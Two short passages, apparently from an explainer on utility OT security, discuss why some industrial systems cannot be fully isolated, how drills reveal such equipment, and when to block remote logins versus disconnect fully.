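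Some systems can't be isolated completely. Sites spread over a wide area may need a phone company's network to coordinate, and the Australian Signals Directorate accepts that encrypted links may be the best they can do. In *New report urges stronger OT security...* (The IT Nerd, 2026), John Strand of Black Hills Information Security argues that some old equipment can't be separated from the rest of the network without serious operational problems. A drill can reveal which equipment has this problem, so the owner can replace it first or protect it in other ways.

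Waiting for proof of an attack avoids these drawbacks, but the utility may then disconnect too late. Respondents to the 2026 SANS survey detected only 41% of incidents within 24 hours, while under the design basis they would have less than an hour. A vague warning is enough to justify blocking remote logins, which has few drawbacks, but full isolation needs a stronger reason, such as a confirmed intrusion at another utility that uses the same controllers.
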